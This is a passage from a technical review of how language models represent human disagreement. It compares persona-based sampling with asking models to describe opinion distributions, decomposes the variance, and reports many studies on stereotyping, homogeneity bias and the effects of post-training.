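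People also tend to be inconsistent in their own answers on the same questions where they disagree with each other. Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) showed this in *Shades of confusion*, with a task since given to language models. They asked 485 people which of 88 colors they most associated with words such as "lemon" and "fairness". Each person answered for 40 words, then answered for the same 40 again. The researchers measured the distance between two choices on a perceptual scale from 0 (identical colors) to about 100 (extremely different colors).

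Across words, the average distance between one person's two choices correlated at 0.81 with the average distance between different people's choices. This suggests that people hold a range of associations, and that the range is wider for words that divide the population. If each person had one fixed color in mind for every word and sometimes clicked on a neighboring one, inconsistency would be about the same for all words. But one person's choices were closer together overall than different people's choices, so people also differed in stable ways. Some of that gap could come from people remembering their first choice, because both rounds took place in one session.

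If political questions behave like color associations, a model whose answers vary more between runs on divisive questions may be imitating how individuals waver rather than how people differ from one another. To tell which, a researcher needs to compare the sizes of the variance components as well as their pattern across questions.

### Personas and the people they describe

The European Social Survey study by Suchecki and Florès makes that comparison for 14,000 respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries. They built one persona from each respondent, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona, and compared the results with the respondents' own answers.

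For each question, they fitted separate regressions to the human answers and to each model's answers, using the 31 attributes in the persona description as predictors, and tested them on respondents left out of the fitting. The table shows averages over all 15 questions, scaled so that the total variance of the human answers is 1.

| Source of answers | Variance the attributes explain | Remaining variance | Total variance |
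|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total spread nearly matches the human total, but comparing only totals misses differences in where the variance comes from. Gemini's personas explain 3.2 times as much variance as the same attributes explain in people, and GPT-5-mini's explain 2.4 times as much. Both models also lack most of the variation found among people who fit the same description. GPT-5-mini has the narrower spread, yet its persona attributes explain slightly more of its variance (73%, against 70% for Gemini), so a model can vary too little overall and still depend too much on the persona.

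People may be harder to predict than GPT-5-mini because their answers are noisy. The survey asked each person only once, so Suchecki and Florès had to assume values for human reliability. If reliability is 0.7, the attributes explain about 27% of the stable variance in human answers, compared with 88% for GPT-5-mini after correcting for its measured consistency across runs. Noise alone would explain the gap only if the reliability of a typical question were about 0.22, which would mean that more than three-quarters of the variation in people's answers was noise.

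Repeated runs didn't produce the missing variation. In the smaller experiment with three runs per persona, GPT-5-mini's run-to-run variance was 0.098 in the same human units, or 12% of the 0.808 that the attributes left unexplained in people. The share ranged from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for whether the country most needs loyalty to its leaders. Suchecki and Florès didn't repeat the experiment with Gemini because they ran that model at a temperature of zero.

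The run-to-run variance of 0.098 is far below what it would be if each run represented a different person who fitted the description, or the same person on another day. The variance would be close to 0.808 in the first case and about 0.30 in the second, at a reliability of 0.7.

Suchecki and Florès conclude that the models give something close to the typical answer for a profile, which the regression on human answers estimates. Gemini's answers correlated with that estimate at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, compared with only 0.44 for the real respondents' own answers. The models were much worse at matching the particular person behind each persona, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26. The regression reached 0.44 from the same attributes, although it had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers.

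The models' averages were wrong too. Across the 15 questions, Gemini's averages differed from the human averages by 0.44 standard deviations, and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50. GPT-5-mini's personas rated other people as fairer and more helpful than the real respondents did, by about one standard deviation in each case. Perspective variance can't reveal such errors, because it measures distances from the model's own average.

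### Fewer independent opinions

The study also tested how closely answers to different questions were related. If a few attributes drive every answer, knowing a persona's opinion on one topic will reveal much about its opinions on others. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates the effective number of independent dimensions in a set of answers. For n questions, it depends on the average squared correlation between pairs of different questions:

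participation ratio = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average squared correlation]

With 15 questions, the ratio is 15 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These values imply a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

Part of this gap may come from noise in the human answers, because random changes weaken correlations. If every human answer had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for noise would lower the human figure to about 7.1. The same correction would lower GPT-5-mini's figure to about 4.1, given its average reliability of 0.825. The difference would then shrink from 4.4 dimensions to 3.0.

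The prompt design may have contributed to these results. The personal values always came last in the description, immediately before the question, which could have made them more influential. Each prompt also told the model to role-play as a "consumer", which is an odd way to introduce questions about religion and immigration. The study didn't vary either choice.

### Why a large perspective variance can mean caricature

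A model that stereotypes people by exaggerating each group's typical views makes its perspectives differ more from each other. Its perspective variance can therefore be large even if it represents few of the views people actually hold.

In an invented example, members of two political parties of equal size answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. The stable variance of the human answers equals the model's perspective variance.

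| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer in each party | 2.7 and 3.3 | 2.2 and 3.8 |
| Variance between parties | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Stable variance within parties | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Perspective variance | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Differences between the parties account for 13% of the stable disagreement among the people but 91% in the model, where members of the same party hardly disagree. If the model's party averages were further apart, at 2 and 4, its perspective variance would rise to 1.06 and it would appear more diverse.

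Real models make both errors. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and portray some answers as nearly universal. The first error raises perspective variance and the second lowers it, so an average over many questions could look about right. A companion article, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to Suchecki and Florès, Pew tried low, medium and high levels of reasoning and found that the models matched people's answers about equally often at each.

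The personas that Bang and colleagues built from demographic and political attributes show the same pattern as the invented example. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as in the human data, depending on the model and survey. The standard deviation within a party was 41% to 91% of the human figure. GPT-6.1 Sol had both the widest gap and the least variation within parties. But it answered all the questions for a persona in one call, so some of its rigidity may come from having its earlier answers in context.

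### Do richer descriptions help?

A longer description might capture the differences between members of the same group. Ahn and colleagues tested this by comparing each prediction with the answer of the person described. This is a stricter test than matching a distribution, because shuffling a model's predictions for a question among the respondents would leave the distribution unchanged but assign the predictions to the wrong people.

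They again removed each question's average human answer, so that a model couldn't score well just by predicting which proposals are popular. They then measured how much of the remaining variance in human answers the predictions explained. In one collection of studies, with 1,728 participants, they compared predictions made with several amounts of information about each person.

| Method | Share of variance between people predicted |
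|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with no description | 0.10% |
| GPT-4.1 with demographics | 2.19% |
| GPT-4.1 with the person's earlier survey records | 4.44% |
| Regression on those records, trained on other people's answers | 9.00% |

More detail helped, but the model still predicted very little. Noise was not the main obstacle. In the data with repeated answers, no method could be expected to predict more than the stable 61.2%, but the language model reached only 5.28%. The regression scored higher, which suggests that the records held useful information that GPT-4.1 didn't use, although the regression was trained on answers to the same questions.

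A person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the stable person-by-item interaction, while the model recovered about 10%. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of variance due to this interaction, but on 29 other questions it recovered only 0.4 of 49.7. Persona prompts may be more useful for political controversies than the overall 10% suggests, but even there the model missed about three-quarters of the interaction.

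Training GPT-4.1 further (fine-tuning it) on people's earlier survey answers made its predictions vary about as much as people do, but that variation corresponded less well to the differences between them. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while the amount of person-by-item interaction it recovered fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71.

Ahn and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a population's distribution of answers without knowing who gave each one. But if they interpret differences between personas as differences between real people, they do need the model to predict individuals' answers.

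### Groups that a model portrays as uniform

Language models also often write more similar stories about members of some groups than about members of others, a tendency known as homogeneity bias. If the only cause were that the model is more certain of each word when writing about those groups, run-to-run randomness could explain the bias, and a higher temperature might correct it.

*Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) tested this explanation with six models. Each model wrote 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, White men and White women, using 200 prompt templates. Software then measured how similar the stories were in meaning. In five models, stories about Black people were more similar to each other than stories about White people were. In a different set of five, stories about women were more similar to each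 other than stories about men were.

The researchers also calculated the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens at every step. It didn't differ significantly between men and women in any model. Differences by race were consistent across both of their uncertainty measures in only two models, where they were about 5%. In those two, the group with lower entropy also had more similar stories, so sampling may partly explain the difference in similarity.

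The results can diverge because entropy at each step doesn't measure how much the choice changes the story. A model that splits its probability evenly between "nurse" and "caregiver" has the same entropy as one that splits it evenly between "nurse" and "pilot", but the second will write more varied stories. Averaging entropy over all the words could also hide a few important choices. The study used no human benchmark and asked for stories about people rather than answers from their point of view, so it doesn't show how far the models depart from real variation among people. For a study of opinions, it suggests calculating perspective variance separately within each group, since equal run-to-run variance doesn't mean that a model portrays the groups as equally varied.

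### Pooling answers from many models

Researchers sometimes look for a wider range of answers by asking several models. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, with eight runs per prompt. When the prompt was "Name a tree", 95% of all answers were "oak".

Combining all the runs mixes variation within models with variation between them, so a model with a stable, unusual preference looks the same as one that samples widely. Claude Fable 5, for example, named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, while most models prefer cheddar. DeepSeek v3.2 also gave many unusual answers, but mostly because its answers varied from run to run. It gave the same answer in all eight runs for only 7 of the 96 categories, compared with 35 for an earlier version, v3-0324.

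Parikh therefore also counted each model's most frequent answer as one vote and compared these votes with the first answers of US undergraduates in published data from around 2004. Across 14 categories, the most popular answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's. The effective number of different answers, which gives less weight to rare ones, was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

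This comparison removes run-to-run variation from the models' answers but not from people's, since each person answered only once and might have answered differently on another day. It therefore probably overstates the gap in stable preferences. The models' pooled answers, which include run-to-run variation, were still much more concentrated than people's. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Measuring how much of the remaining difference is stable would require asking each person more than once.

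The category of countries was an exception. Two-thirds of the undergraduates named the United States, their own country, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices across countries such as Japan, France and Canada. The undergraduates agreed because they shared a perspective that the prompt didn't give the models. A wider spread of answers can therefore come from the lack of a perspective as well as from a variety of perspectives.

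### Three checks on perspective variance

For perspective variance to count as evidence that a model represents human disagreement, it should be about as large as the variance among people, the model's answers should be coherent across related questions, and the differences between groups should match real differences. All three checks require human data.

To check the size of the model's spread, a researcher compares its perspective variance on each question with the stable part of the human variance. An average over questions can make the match look closer than it is. In the repeated runs of Suchecki and Florès, the variance between GPT-5-mini's personas averaged 0.518 in human units. If human reliability were 0.7 on every question, this would be 74% of the stable human variance, but the figure would be 12% for interest in politics and 183% for whether children should learn obedience.

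Coherence means that opinions on different questions are related to each other as strongly as they are in people. A researcher should compare these correlations at similar levels of reliability, because noise weakens them:

observed correlation = correlation between stable opinions × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

Suppose people's stable opinions on two issues correlate at 0.30 and both questions have a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation would then be 0.21. A model whose personas have stable opinions that correlate at 0.60 would produce the same 0.21 if its reliability on both questions were only 0.35. The model's stable correlation would be twice as high as people's, but the error wouldn't show in the observed correlation because randomness in the model's answers would lower it to 0.21.

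The remedies that made Bang and colleagues' personas answer more randomly had this problem. On one survey, they left the retest reliability of Qwen's personas at 33% to 59% of the human level. The error score for the difference between the personas' correlations and the human ones was 1.46 to 1.87, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. When the researchers sharpened the answer probabilities to make the personas about as consistent as people, the error rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. Personas with lasting disagreements with their party reached 95% of human reliability with a lower error of 1.68.

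A model needs to reproduce both the direction and the size of differences between groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models on questionnaires about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had completed, changing one detail of a persona at a time and measuring how far its answers moved. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved them by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44 in people. The human differences are uncertain because the sample was so small, but these results suggest that models don't exaggerate every group difference the way they exaggerate differences between political parties.

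The same models still failed in other ways. A persona's answers varied less across questions than a real employee's, with an average standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined six kinds of similarity to human data, including distributions, correlations and group differences, into a score with a maximum of 1. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates answers with the same distributions and correlations as a sample of people, scored 0.82 after being fitted to data from other employees. The real answers of the people behind the personas scored 0.89. Researchers with enough human data to run the checks should therefore include such a statistical baseline, because it can reproduce much of the structure of human disagreement without a language model.

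## Asking the model to describe the range of views

The studies so far count the answers a model gives over many runs. A researcher can instead ask for the whole distribution in one response, for example by asking, "What percentage of US adults would say yes to lowering the voting age to 16, and what percentage would say no?" A model that replies "60% yes, 40% no" has described a divided public, even if it answers "yes" in all 100 runs when asked for its own view.

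A model can have information about disagreement even if its sampled answers vary little. If it always gives the most common answer, it will answer "yes" every time, whether its training data indicated that 60% or 99% of people would say "yes". Asking the model for the percentage can distinguish these cases.

If the model describes a 60/40 split, its description still fits the undecided respondent, the firm camps and the leaning groups equally well. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to ask a further question, such as what percentage of people would give the same answer if asked again. The correct replies would be 52%, 100% and 70%, respectively.

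### Sampling from shares stated in the prompt

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether models can follow a distribution that the prompt spells out. In one task, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer "A" with 70% probability and "B" with 30%, then made 200 separate calls at temperature 1. The model answered "A" every time. For each of the six target distributions that allowed more than one answer, one answer accounted for over 94% of the calls.

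| Shares stated in the prompt | Most common answer in 200 calls |
|---|---|
| 70%, 30% (letters) | 100% |
| 70%, 30% (numbers) | 100% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 98% |
| 50% for 1, 50% for 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100% |
| 20% for each of five numbers | 94.3% |

The model did take account of the instruction. When the researchers swapped the shares for "A" and "B", all 200 answers changed to "B".

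Raising the temperature couldn't fix this. With the 70/30 instruction, the raw scores of the two answers differed by 14.75. Odds of 70 to 30 require a difference of 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30. Reducing the difference that much would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allowed a maximum of 2.

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five target distributions. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call, with additions such as a warning about the model's bias, 20 worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. For these prompts, the average total variation distance between the answers and the target was between 0.43 and 0.52, although step-by-step reasoning reduced the distance for a fair coin to 0.11. The other two prompts asked the model to describe the distribution, either as a list of 20 answers or as probabilities, and both had an average distance of 0.03.

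One of the failed prompts told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it to an answer, so that on the 70/30 task any number below 0.7 meant "A". The model's numbers on that task all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered "A".

Listing 20 answers in one response can't replace 20 separate runs for calculating variance, which requires independent answers. The model put the answers in nearly the same order each time, and when the researchers asked for a list of only one answer, the errors returned to between 0.30 and 0.60. The model seems to compose a list with the right proportions instead of drawing each entry independently.

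Describing these targets was easy because the prompt already contained the answer. The error of 0.03 rules out missing information as the cause of the sampling failure, but it doesn't show whether the model can accurately describe what a real public thinks.

Jang and colleagues repeated the five tasks with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. The average sampling error ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5.4 to 0.47 for Llama 3.3 70B, but no list was off by more than 0.05 on any task. The models differed more when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in every call, while GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls.

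### Describing real opinions

Real opinions are a harder test because the model itself has to supply the share of people who give each answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared several ways of getting a group's answers from five models. It used US and international survey questions and people's ratings of how likely they were to read certain books. The table shows the average total variation distance between GPT-4's distributions and the human ones.

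| Method | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| Percentages for each answer | 0.229 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.273 |
| A sequence of 30 answers in one response | 0.278 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.363 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were further from human opinion than an equal split was. Flattening the probabilities removed half of the error, which suggests that they were informative but too concentrated. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose error fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

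The 30-answer sequence did worse than the percentages for every model, by 9% to 44%. Some of this gap comes from the sequence's length, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from that distribution by 0.115 on average. The figures also include results from prompts that gave the model the group's real answers to five similar questions, so they don't measure unaided knowledge.

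Jang and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-4o to estimate Pew survey results on 100 questions, each with five answer options. In one, they gave the model 100 personas with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party, and called it once per persona for each question. The combined answers had an average distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. In the other, a single call with no persona asked for the share of the population that would choose each option, and the average distance was 0.22.

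Sampling error explains little of the difference, since 100 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by at most about 0.08 on average. The wrong mix of personas doesn't explain it either, because the distance was 0.48 even when the researchers drew the personas from the people who had answered each Pew question.

To measure run-to-run variation, Jang and colleagues made 50 calls for each of 100 persona-question pairs. The answer was the same in all 50 calls for 57 pairs, and in more than 90% of calls for 80 pairs. Suchecki and Florès found that real people who fit the same description disagree far more.

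Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, description was more accurate than persona sampling, with an average error of 0.34 compared with 0.49. Description was also more accurate for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose errors were 0.24 to 0.29 for description and 0.44 to 0.53 for sampling.

Some simulations need a separate answer from each persona. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the persona's position in the prompt, which cut GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. The gaps between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real ones (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68), so the extra variation wasn't just noise. In a variance study, however, the added spread would count as an effect of wording, not of perspective.

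### Results from newer models

More recent models show the same gap, with some exceptions. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a public dataset of answers to a 50-question personality test. In the sampled version, a model predicted individual respondents' answers, and the researchers combined its predictions. In the described version, the model gave the population's distribution directly.

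The table shows the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution, which is the average number of scale points answers would need to move to turn one distribution into the other. Resampling the human answers gives a distance of about 0.26, so a model can't be expected to do much better.

| Model | Sampled from demographics | Described | Sampled from a person's other answers | Described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
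| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

When prompts included only demographics, sampling the three general-purpose models gave results about twice as far from people's answers as asking the models to describe the range of views. When each prompt instead included the respondent's other 49 answers, sampling became slightly more accurate than asking for a description. Part of the sampling problem therefore comes from prompts that contain too little information about each person.

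Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did better in both cases when sampled than when asked for a description. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better when sampled on a task that asked for people's ages given their personality scores. A model can therefore reproduce a spread of behavior that it describes badly, so neither a poor description nor a narrow set of sampled answers proves that the model lacks the information.

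### How post-training affects sampling

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had been through post-training. The task prompts again included the target shares.

| Model family | Sampling error, base model | Sampling error, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

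The base models weren't reliable either, and each missed at least two of the five targets by more than 0.20. The instruction-tuned Llama model did better than its base on one target, a 70/30 split. But the average error was higher after instruction tuning in every family, including Mistral's, whose developers say they post-trained it on example answers without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

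The ability to describe a distribution did not decline in the same way. When asked for lists of 20 answers, the Llama base model had an average error of 0.08, and the instruction-tuned version had an average error of 0.06.

OLMo-2, a model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training, shows when the sampling error grows.

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Sampling error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
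| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Each stage builds on the one before, so the figures show where the error increased but not what each kind of training would do alone.

To check whether any further training would have had the same effect, Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained to predict trillions more tokens of text, with no instruction training. Its error was 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203 and far below the instruction-tuned version's 0.540.

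The base models had seen three worked examples in the prompt and the instruction-tuned models none, which could have affected the comparison, so the researchers ran another experiment with the same prompt throughout. They calculated how post-training had changed the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), then added different amounts of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the error rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. OLMo-2's first stage showed a similar pattern.

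These results concern a model's ability to follow stated proportions, and whether post-training also narrows the opinions a model represents needs separate evidence.

Training can also reduce the error. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, had a small instruction-tuned model answer the same prompt 64 times, and rewarded each answer according to how far its target share exceeded its frequency among the other 63. An answer that appeared too often was therefore penalized. On new prompts that stated the proportions of colored balls in an urn or of opinions in a country, the training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond what chance would produce. The trained model also improved by 56% to 69% when the prompt left out the shares, so it had learned to do more than copy percentages. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.1 percentage points.

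The same study shows that description can fail too. When the model had to calculate unfamiliar probability distributions from a formula, the percentages it wrote were as inaccurate as its samples.

### Good scores without good knowledge

A description can score well just by spreading the answers widely. Suppose the human shares for four options are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Someone who knows nothing about the population and guesses 25% for each option has a total variation distance of 0.20 from these shares, compared with 0.60 for someone who correctly names the most popular option but gives it 100%.

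Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured the spread of answers on a scale from 0 for a single answer to 1 for equal shares. Human answers averaged 0.75, six models' descriptions of the range of views averaged 0.85, and the models' token probabilities averaged 0.32. The descriptions were too even, but much closer to the human spread than the token probabilities were.

On the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries, descriptions improved on token probabilities mainly in matching the spread of people's answers. They were little better at identifying the most popular answer. On a scale where 1 means always choosing that answer, three models scored 0.77 to 0.81 with descriptions and 0.75 to 0.81 with token probabilities.

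The resulting scores can be misleading. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct for descriptions without naming a country, the results matched Mongolia second best of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers happened to be close to an equal split. A study should therefore report the model's score alongside the score for giving every answer an equal share. In the comparison by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4 had an error of 0.229, against 0.363 for equal shares.

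Liu and colleagues also found that the most likely answer in the description differed from the most likely one-token answer on 37% of the World Values Survey questions. The majority view in a model's description may therefore be one that the model would rarely express when asked to answer as a member of the group.

A model could also produce accurate percentages by recalling published survey results. Pew had published the surveys that Jang and colleagues used before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the personality answers in *BehaviorBench* are also public. Recall is fine for someone who only wants the right percentage, but a model that has memorized "60% support votes at 16" may be unable to describe what supporters think about a related proposal. To test for recall, a researcher could compare the model's error on published questions with its error on similar questions asked after its training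 data ended. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that, without human results, nobody can know in advance how accurate a description will be for a new population.

Descriptions can repeat stereotypes too. Suppose 65% of one party and 45% of another support a proposal, and the parties are the same size. A model that describes support as 85% and 25% gets the overall figure of 55% right but triples the gap between the parties. Asking about each group separately and comparing the gaps with human data would reveal the exaggeration. Even without human data, a researcher can tell that something is wrong if the group figures, weighted by group size, don't average to the model's overall figure.

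### The variance of repeated descriptions

A model may give 60% in one run and 64% in the next, so a study should collect several descriptions with several wordings. For one question and one population, the variance of the described share is:

σ²(described share) = σ²(wording) + σ²(run)

Suppose the model's estimates of the share of people who answer "yes" average 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between wordings and 2 points between runs of the same wording. With 5 wordings and 4 runs of each, the standard error of the average is √(4²/5 + 2²/20), or about 1.8 points.

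This variance measures how stable the model's estimate is, and is separate from the disagreement the model describes. If someone picks a description at random and then draws a "yes" or "no" from it, the variance of the answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By the law of total variance, this is the sum of the variance between descriptions, which is 0.002 (the 16 and 4 above, converted from percentage points), and the disagreement within the described population, which is 0.238. In a study of personas, by contrast, disagreement is the variance between perspectives.

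If the researcher asks about several groups, the equation gains a group component and a group-by-wording component:

σ²(described share) = σ²(group) + σ²(wording) + σ²(group by wording) + σ²(run)

Comparing the group component with the variance between the real groups' shares tests for the exaggeration in the example of the two parties. For questions with more than two answers, the researcher can calculate the components for each answer's share and add them up.

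In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatable descriptions are. They asked nine open models how likely a traveler was to choose each of 300 US airports, repeating each prompt 20 times. The most likely destinations were fairly stable, and most of the variation was among unlikely ones. When Llama 3.3 70B had to name a single destination instead, it chose the same airport in all 300 calls, although one of its descriptions listed 35 destinations.

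Stable descriptions weren't necessarily accurate. The researchers compared distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. Descriptions from the same model differed by an average of 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.15 for the 405-billion-parameter one, but the two models' descriptions differed from each other by 0.36, so they can't both be accurate about the same traveler. The study had no human choices to compare the descriptions with, so it measured only their reliability.

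The results also depend on which quantity is decomposed. In the airport study, differences between models accounted for 46% of the variance in how many destinations a description included, while differences between personas accounted for none. Yet changing the traveler's age shifted the probabilities by an average divergence of 0.33. Two descriptions can list the same number of destinations but disagree about which ones are popular, so a researcher who wants to know whether descriptions differ between groups should decompose the probabilities rather than the number of destinations.

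## Scoring pluralistic alignment

Researchers usually test a model for one of the three types of pluralism at a time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a type of pluralism and a group of real people to compare the model with. Those 29 works contained 38 combinations of type and comparison group, of which 18 concerned distributional pluralism, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. A model can do well on one type and badly on the others, and the score for each type depends on different variance components.

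### Four models and three scores

Suppose 60% of a population firmly supports lowering the voting age to 16 and 40% firmly opposes it. Four hypothetical models face the question:

- The mixed model represents firm perspectives. Without a persona prompt, it answers as a supporter in 60% of runs and as an opponent in 40%. With one, it answers as that person would.
- The undecided model says "yes" with a probability of 0.6 in every run, whatever persona it receives.
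- The balanced model always gives the same paragraph, which sets out the case for and against.
- The fourth model always says "yes".

| | Mixed | Undecided | Balanced | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between runs without a persona | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Perspective variance | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributional: total variation distance from the population | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Overton: views covered in one response | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
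| Steerable: agreement with a supporter persona | 100% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Steerable: agreement with an opponent persona | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The mixed and undecided models tie on the distributional score because that score uses only the total shares. The balanced model is the only one with full Overton coverage, even though its answers have no variance. Its distributional score depends on how the researcher codes its paragraph. In the table, the paragraph counts as a third answer that nobody in the population gave, but a test that forced the model to choose "yes" or "no" would measure something else.

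Pooling runs or averaging scores would hide differences between the models. Pooling 100 runs before counting views would make the mixed and undecided models also appear to have full Overton coverage, although each reader would see only one side. Averaging the two steerable scores would give 50% to both the undecided model and the one that always says "yes".

The mixed model's perfect steerable score is an assumption. A model could answer from a firm perspective within each conversation and still ignore persona prompts.

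### When the total distribution is enough

Someone who wants to estimate what share of the public supports a proposal needs only the total distribution, so the mixed and undecided models are equally useful. Most distributional benchmarks measure this ability. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers and scored 45 models by how much they improved on giving every option an equal share:

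score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / equal split's distance from people)

An equal split is only 0.1 from a 60/40 population. On a dataset of such questions, the mixed and undecided models would score 100, and the one that always says "yes" would score −300. In practice, the best model in 2025 scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Instruction-tuned models stated the share for each answer instead of answering repeatedly, so their scores reflect how well they could describe the split.

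The source of the variation matters when a researcher uses a model to simulate people. Suppose the same 60% of the population also supports letting 16-year-olds stand for office. If the researcher keeps each simulated person's perspective fixed across questions, the mixed model answers "yes" to both proposals 60% of the time. The undecided model has a 60% chance of answering "yes" to each question independently, so it answers "yes" to both only 36% of the time. It matches the level of support for each proposal but badly underestimates how many people support both.

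The source also matters for individual users. If both models are given a user's perspective and should answer from it, the mixed model's answers will match every user's view. The undecided model's answers will match the views of 60% of supporters and 40% of opponents, or 52% of users overall.

Errors about different groups can also cancel out in the total, as in the earlier example of the two parties. Scoring each group separately fixes this but can still miss how much the groups differ. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how far each country's answers were from the average across countries, then divided the simulated figure by the human one. A result of 100% means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. They tested four open-weight models on values questions covering six countries and a personality test covering three.

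Detailed personas matched individual countries best in six of eight comparisons, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but preserved only 14% to 59% of the differences between countries. Prompts that named only the country exaggerated those differences to 184% to 501% of their actual size. The usual score can fail to reveal these distortions because real countries differ by much less than the models' typical error. On the values questions, giving every country the same average answers would have produced an error only 9% as large as the typical model's. The detailed personas may have flattened the differences partly because the researchers sampled the personas' attributes without regard to country. Measuring the size of the differences can't detect two countries swapping places, so a separate check of direction is needed.

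### Sampling error in both distributions

Even a perfect model will have a nonzero distance from the survey results, because both sets of answers are samples. For a yes-or-no question with a true "yes" share of s, the average distance from chance alone is about:

0.8 × √[s(1 − s) × (1 / number of people + 1 / number of runs)]

For a 60/40 split, 1,000 respondents and 100 independent runs give an expected distance of 0.04. With only 30 respondents, the expected distance doubles to 0.08, and more runs can't reduce it below 0.07.

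The formula assumes independent answers. If a researcher draws 20 personas at random from the population and runs each five times, the standard error of the model's "yes" share is:

√[σ²(perspective) / 20 + σ²(run) / 100]

This is 0.05 for the undecided model but 0.11 for the mixed one, whose repeated answers add no information about the population. Therefore, even someone who wants only the total share needs the variance components to calculate its margin of error.

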